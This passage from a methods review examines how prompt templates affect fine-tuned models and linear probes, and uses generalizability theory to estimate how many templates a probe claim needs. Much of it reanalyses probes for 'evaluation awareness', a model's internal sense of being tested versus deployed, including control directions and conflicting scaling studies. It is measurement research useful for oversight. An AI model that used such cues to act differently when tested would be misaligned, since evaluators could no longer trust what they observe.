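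By contrast, Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found that accuracy stayed high when they tested fine-tuned models with two new prompt formats. They fine-tuned three small GPT-2 models to classify film reviews with a prompt that ends in "Sentiment:", then tested them with a question-and-answer format and with a format designed for the answers "good" and "bad". When they gave the original models a few solved examples instead of fine-tuning them, accuracy dropped sharply with "good" and "bad", especially in the largest model.

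Raja and Vats take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches the task independently of its wording. But their formula for the fine-tuned models picks the class with the highest score. If the models never had to write "good" or "bad", changing the answer words could not cause errors. Only a few words around the review changed, and the review itself contains most of the evidence for its sentiment. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the new templates required a different kind of output in one study and probably only the same choice between two classes in the other.

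Such studies are also hard to compare because they use different models and tasks. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues address this in *When Punctuation Matters* by testing four methods for making models robust to prompt format within one framework. The methods include fine-tuning and changes to the examples in the prompt, and the tests cover 8 models, 52 tasks and several types of distribution shift.

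Sadrieh provides the most detailed results on training with many templates, using two Llama and two Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The main score measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one. On unseen tasks, models trained on a shuffled mixture of templates scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than the average of the models trained on one template. The models trained on the mixture also had more training steps, because every example appeared once per template. Sadrieh argues that this matters little because longer training brought no improvement in early tests.

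The mixture's advantage was larger on new examples in templates from the training data, which suggests that much of the advantage came from familiarity with those templates. Scores generally rose with the number of templates, but each additional one helped less. For the smallest Llama model, two templates gave a higher average score than three, probably because the third template was poor.

Choosing one good template was not a reliable substitute for training on a mixture. Sadrieh picked the best template for each dataset in hindsight, and training on these made the smallest Llama model worse. The best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of the datasets. Choosing a template at random was the most stable option, but it still did worse than the mixture.

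Few templates are good or bad for every example. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template for each example and compared it with the gap between the templates' average scores. The gap between averages was less than half as large, so most of the sensitivity came from particular combinations of template and example. If probe scores behave the same way, subtracting a template's mean activation would leave much of the template's effect in place.

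Sadrieh also examined training on several templates of the same example together. For 57% of the weights in the smaller Llama model, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging these changes reduced their overall size by about a fifth. Sadrieh then kept only the changes in the dominant direction for each weight. This roughly halved the variation between templates in the two small models, where training updated all the weights, but had no advantage in the two larger models, where training updated only a small set of added weights.

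Two methods that directly reward consistency were less successful. One penalises differences between a model's outputs under different templates. In the Llama models, it made outputs more consistent on familiar tasks and templates, but not on new ones. The other makes a model's activations for the same example more similar across templates. Sadrieh applied it to the last token of the prompt in the two small models. The activations became much more similar, but the answers became neither more accurate nor more stable, so similar activations are not enough to make answers robust. Sadrieh did not test whether they would help a probe.

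Even with these methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% to 57% of a model's average score. The gap shrank in all four models when Sadrieh scored the listed answer to which each model gave the highest probability, instead of the answer it wrote. Together with the results of Sakai and colleagues, this suggests that a good part of fine-tuned models' sensitivity to templates comes from how they express an answer.

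A probe outputs a score, so it can't answer in the wrong format, but the template's answer format can still affect it, especially at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its first answer token. A probe trained there on a template with lettered answers may partly detect which letter comes next, and that signal will be missing or misleading when the template asks for a number. To avoid this, a developer can use one answer format for all inputs, or vary the format in training so that no letter always goes with the same label.

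## How many templates a claim about a probe needs

Testing a probe on 10,000 examples in one template gives a precise estimate of its score on that template, but doesn't show how much the score varies between templates. The number of templates needed depends on this variation and on what the claim is about, such as the probe's average score, its worst score or a comparison between language models.

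### Why more examples do not help

Suppose a probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.08 across templates. Its score on one randomly chosen template will typically differ from the average over all templates by about 0.08. Testing on more examples makes the estimate for that template more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the average.

Averaging over k random templates reduces the standard error to 0.08/√k. The researcher also has to estimate the 0.08 from the same k scores, which widens the interval when k is small. A 95% interval typically extends about 0.13 on either side of the average with four templates, 0.06 with nine and 0.04 with twenty. With two templates it extends 0.72, which is too wide to be useful for a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

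Claims about the worst case need more templates. If a probe fails on one template in ten, a random sample of nine templates has a 39% chance of including no failures. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 29 templates.

Psycholinguists have discussed this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with an experiment that compares some nouns with some verbs. The researcher wants a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but analyzes the data as if the chosen words were the only ones. Testing one template and drawing a conclusion about prompts in general is the same mistake.

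If a study ignores the variation between templates, adding examples without adding templates makes the error larger. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-scan experiments in which the response varied moderately from one stimulus to another. Their participants correspond to examples here, and their stimuli to templates. Accounting for the variation between stimuli reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

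*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern when language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The usual 95% interval, based on one judge and one prompt, was reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because it narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

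### Splitting the variance of a score

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to study the reliability of tests, measures how much each choice in a measurement contributes to the variation in its results. Suppose that a researcher builds the same kind of probe for several language models and scores every model with k templates and n blocks of examples. Four quantities then determine how reliably the scores rank the models:

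| Variance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| V_m | Differences between the models' average scores |
| V_mt | How much those differences change from template to template |
| V_mi | How much they change from one block of examples to another |
| V_res | Remaining variation |

If model A beats model B under one template and loses to it under another, this adds to V_mt. The reliability of the models' average scores is

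V_m / (V_m + V_mt/k + V_mi/n + V_res/(kn))

This coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores in two studies that each draw their own templates and examples. A conventional target is 0.80. More examples reduce only the last two terms, so when k is 1, V_mt stays at full size however many examples are used.

For example, let V_m = 1, V_mt = 2, V_mi = 0.05 and V_res = 0.5:

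| Templates | Blocks of examples | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.80 |

*Values calculated from the formula with invented variances.*

One template with four blocks requires as many scores as four templates with one block, but the second design is almost twice as reliable. The number of templates needed depends heavily on V_mt. If V_mt were 0.1 instead of 2, a single template with four blocks would have a reliability of 0.81.

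If a template lowers every model's score by the same amount, the formula leaves out that shift because it doesn't change the ranking. The shift matters when a researcher compares scores with a fixed standard or with a study that used other templates. For those comparisons, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) describes a second coefficient that counts such shifts as error and so can't be higher than the first.

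### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël applied this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, using the 36 pairs of six test framings and six ordinary-use framings around identical task text. One test framing tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. The ordinary-use framings include a private everyday chat and an agent midway through a job for a user.

Noël built a direction from each pair, using activations averaged over the prompt's tokens, and scored every direction on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which are labeled "testing" or "deployment". The framing therefore varied only in the data used to build each direction.

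As in earlier studies, the score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 across layers. An AUROC of 0.2 scores the same as 0.8, so the score does not distinguish correct rankings from the reversed ones that a change of template can cause.

The main comparison uses four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives their scores for three pairs that share the test framing about supervisors:

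| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Application serving its users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

*Scores from Noël. The correlations use the logarithm of model size.*

A researcher who used only the first pair would conclude that evaluation awareness increases with model size, while one who used only the third would conclude that it decreases. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

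Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one pair of framings and one block of examples, the reliability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited examples would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541. The variance from models responding differently to different framings was 13.4 times that from models responding differently to different examples.

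The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 independently written templates would, because each framing appears in six pairs. Noël calculated a coefficient of 0.257 for the full design, but an analysis that ignored the shared framings would have given 0.629. Templates that combine a few openings with a few closing questions call for the same caution.

The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading only the last token gave similar results (0.98 and 0.35). A rotation this large can lower AUROC a lot or very little, depending on how far apart the classes are.

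The near-perfect agreement within a pair is partly due to the design. The task text is identical under both framings, so the subtraction cancels most of its effect and leaves mainly the effect of the framings. A single task produced almost the same direction as the full set. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, so averaging over many framings might isolate something more general.

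Besides the wording, published descriptions of the method don't specify which layers to consider when choosing the best one, whether to drop the start-of-text token and tokens that contain only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts, or how the file encodes line breaks. Noël tested 12 versions of the pipeline that all fit the published description. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, a change in how a file stored line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

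Adding other model families to the comparison did not help. Noël also analysed seven models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, and the coefficient for comparing families on a single pair of framings was 0.00002. The Gemma model has no system role, so its framings had to be placed in the user's turn, which mixes the effect of the model family with that of the chat template.

Including three SmolLM2 models raised this coefficient to 0.640. Noël does not treat the increase as an improvement, because every SmolLM2 model has fewer than 2 billion parameters and the apparent difference between families could be a difference in size. A reliability coefficient depends on which models are compared, and adding a very different model can raise it without improving the measurement.

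### A control direction

The test prompts have a surface cue of the kind that Devbunova's swapped layouts revealed. Prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. It relied on words such as "choice" for one class and "write" for the other.

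This result means that a direction can score well by responding to layout or source alone. The word-count classifier isn't necessarily better than the probes at detecting evaluations, because it trained on labelled prompts from the test set and the probes did not.

An AUROC of 0.5 is also the wrong baseline for this score. The score takes the best result from dozens of layers and counts reversed rankings as successes, so even a meaningless direction will score well above 0.5. Noël measured how far above by permuting the labels, which adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to directions that need no training.

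The published probes that Noël checked use pairs of prompts in which the same question has two different answers. Subtracting the activation for one answer from the activation for the other gives a difference vector for each question, and the average of these vectors is the probe direction. The control multiplies each difference by a random sign before averaging:

d = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

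Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations for question i, and n is the number of questions. The prompts, the tokens and the choice of layer stay the same, so only the link between activations and labels disappears. Repeating this 200 times gives the mean and standard deviation of the control score.

Noël compared the control with published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. The published code contains two prompt layouts, one with a system turn and one without, and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. Across both layouts, the control reached between 70% and 116% of the published score.

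For the 0.5B model, the published score was 0.211, and the control averaged 0.148 with one layout and 0.206 with the other. For the 7B model, the published score of 0.190 was below the control with either layout (0.220 and 0.203). One model beat the control by at least two standard deviations with the system layout, and two other models did with the user layout. Which models appeared to be aware of evaluations therefore depended on an undocumented formatting choice.

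Directions for refusal had a similar problem. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering both refusal and evaluation awareness, only three beat the control by two standard deviations. A score no better than the control means that this test can't distinguish a meaningful direction from a meaningless one, though the model may still have the information.

### Two studies of model size

Two earlier studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Both follow the method of Nguyen and colleagues, build their directions from the same 203 question pairs and test them on the same 400 prompts.

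Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. They report that the score increases with model size as a power law. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because those models' scores followed an unusual pattern, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data. GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with the two others they tried.

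Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes in some families. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 for the 2B model to 0.660 for the 9B model and 0.586 for the 27B model. In Qwen2.5, it rose and fell without a clear trend. Manek also reports that the best layer for the probe moves earlier as models grow. In Qwen2.5, it was 96% and 97% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B models, but only 2% and 3% of the way through the 14B and 32B models.

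Noël's reanalysis gives limited support to the first study's main result. The correlation between score and size in the data of Chaudhary and colleagues was 0.600, and it was still 0.561 after subtracting the advantage that models get from having more layers to choose from. A stronger check with the label-permuted control has not been done because it would require running all 15 models again. Noël also found that two of the score files released with these studies seem to have their rows and columns swapped, and that the sign of a published relationship with size depends on which arrangement is correct.

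Manek's result about depth held up less well. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically varied over a range of 26% of the model's layers, and 83% in the least stable case, because many layers had almost the same AUROC. Noël concludes that the method can't establish a shift in depth. This may be too strict for the Qwen2.5 models, where the reported shift covers over 90% of the layers and there are two models at each end. Smaller differences in depth are not reliable on this evidence.

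Noël attributes the disagreement about size to the choice of framing, since both results fall within the range produced by the 36 pairs. This goes beyond the evidence, because both studies used the same question pairs, and identical wording can't explain why the results differ. The studies also tested different models. The only families they shared were Gemma and Llama, and they used different generations of each.

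The instructions around the questions are a more plausible cause of the disagreement between the two studies. According to the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment when they built the direction, but left this instruction out during the test. Chaudhary and colleagues included it both times. The post describes an experiment with all four combinations on Gemma 3 models. Adding the instruction when building the direction lowered AUROC for the 1B model but raised it substantially for the 4B model, where it also moved the best layer from the first to a late one. The instruction can therefore change both the score and the best layer, but these results don't show that it caused the disagreement.

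Framing could also explain the unusual Qwen scores. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones under 18 of the 36 pairs. If exposure to the benchmark were responsible, the pattern should appear under most framings. Manek tested directly for memorised test prompts and found no sign of them, but the models may still have read more general discussions of AI evaluation.

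### How far the result holds

Four models is a very small sample for a correlation. If the models' scores were normally distributed and unrelated to model size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. The range from −0.988 to +0.939 is therefore about what noise would produce.

Noël anticipated this objection and fitted the relationship with size separately on two halves of the test prompts. The slopes for the 36 pairs had a correlation of 0.776 between halves, which implies a reliability of about 0.874 for the full test set. The slopes therefore depend little on which test prompts were used, but the same framings could give different slopes on four other models.

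For the same reason, the figure of 0.8% is very imprecise. Even with normally distributed values, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four of them runs from about a third of the estimate to about 14 times the estimate.

Another concern is that Noël wrote the framings to differ from one another, and more varied templates make V_mt larger. Noël replies that the framings are no more extreme than those researchers already use, because the published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs. But that range covers nearly all possible correlations, so almost any published result would fall within it.

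Some of the framings differ in meaning as well as wording. A model could reasonably represent an agent working through a job differently from an assistant in a private chat. Kishore warns that paraphrases inflate the measured error if they change what the researcher is measuring, and hide the error if they are nearly identical. Noël's results are strong evidence that a direction built from one contrast can't stand for evaluation awareness in general. They are weaker evidence of how much a score would vary among close paraphrases of a single framing.

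To check whether the results hold for other models, Noël repeated the experiment on two more series:

| Models | Sizes tested | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Coefficient for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

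*Results from Noël. The Qwen2.5 coefficient differs from the 0.018 above because this comparison uses a slightly different calculation.*

Both signs occur in every series, and the coefficient for a single pair is always far below 0.80. Qwen3 gave similar results with its thinking-mode chat template. The sizes of the effects differ a great deal, though. On OLMo-2, the score rises with model size under most framings, but a researcher who picked one pair at random would get the opposite sign about one time in six.

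Noël's estimate that a comparison needs about nine templates also rests on the assumption that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. This assumption is generous, because those scores come from one set of question pairs and some of their spread may be due to the wording. With the differences between models that Noël measured on Qwen2.5, the coefficient levels off at 0.541, so no number of templates would bring it to 0.80.

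When the analysis accounts for the shared framings, the requirement is 56 test framings. On OLMo-2, where Noël could use the measured differences between models, the formula gives ten templates. Nine or ten templates is therefore a reasonable starting point for this kind of probe, but not a general rule.

### Choosing the number for a new study

Wording matters much less in some other evaluations. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, the effect of the prompt on the overall score was about 14% of the spread between 15 models. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8%. Both evaluations tested models' answers, not probes, but they show that the number of templates used in one study can't simply be applied to another.

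The results also depend on which templates a researcher includes. In Messing's analysis of multiple-choice exam questions, four prompts together explained 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. If these had been counted as wrong, the prompts would have explained 70% of the variance. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it changed the answer format. This makes sense for a study of careful paraphrases, but a probe that has to work on users' text may well be applied to instructions that leave something out.

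Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variation comes from. For a probe, this could mean running a few hundred examples through several templates on each model, estimating the four variances and using them in the formula to choose k and n. The pilot needs more than three or four templates. In Kishore's simulated example, four prompts gave an estimated variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that three phrasings leave the estimate imprecise. Kishore suggests using six to ten.

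A high coefficient doesn't show that the probe measures the right property. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated scores, and because this preference was the same for every prompt and model, it made the scores look more reliable. Similarly, a surface cue that appears in all the templates can produce stable differences between models. More templates would not remove the cue, so the matched negatives and swapped formats are still necessary.

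### What to report

The score for every template is the most useful result to publish, since an average hides both reversals and failures on single templates. Publishing AUROC itself, rather than its distance from 0.5, keeps reversals visible. The templates should appear verbatim, including spaces and line breaks, with a note of which ones the researcher used to choose the layer or the threshold. Readers also need to know if the templates combine a few shared parts, so they can judge how many are independent.

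The report should also state the reading position or pooling rule, the exact chat template, how special tokens are treated and the rule for choosing a layer. In the OLMo-2 series, for example, the smaller models add a start-of-text token but the 32B model doesn't, so Noël had to leave that token out of the average for all of them. Publishing the token sequence for one complete prompt would answer most such questions.

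Each score should be reported with that of a control direction built with the same prompts, tokens and choice of layer. The control's average score and standard deviation show how much of the original score the procedure produces without meaningful labels. Noël's results with two prompt layouts suggest calculating the control separately for each template.

Confidence intervals should reflect the choice of templates as well as examples. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes one way to do this. The researcher puts the probe's scores in a table with a row for each template and a column for each example, then draws rows and columns at random with replacement and keeps the cells where they meet. If a template is drawn twice and an example three times, their shared cell counts six times. The researcher calculates the average AUROC from these cells, repeats the process thousands of times,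 and uses the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. Drawing only columns would give an interval that applies only to the chosen templates.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind, but that the pigeonhole bootstrap usually overestimates it slightly. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) uses this bootstrap to compare language-model systems, with questions and repeated runs in place of examples and templates. It tests both systems on the same questions so that differences in difficulty cancel. For the same reason, a comparison between two probes should use the same examples and templates for both.

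The bootstrap works poorly with very few templates. With three, it can draw only ten different combinations of rows, and it underestimates the variance due to template differences by a third on average. In that case, it is better to list the three scores and limit the claim to those templates.
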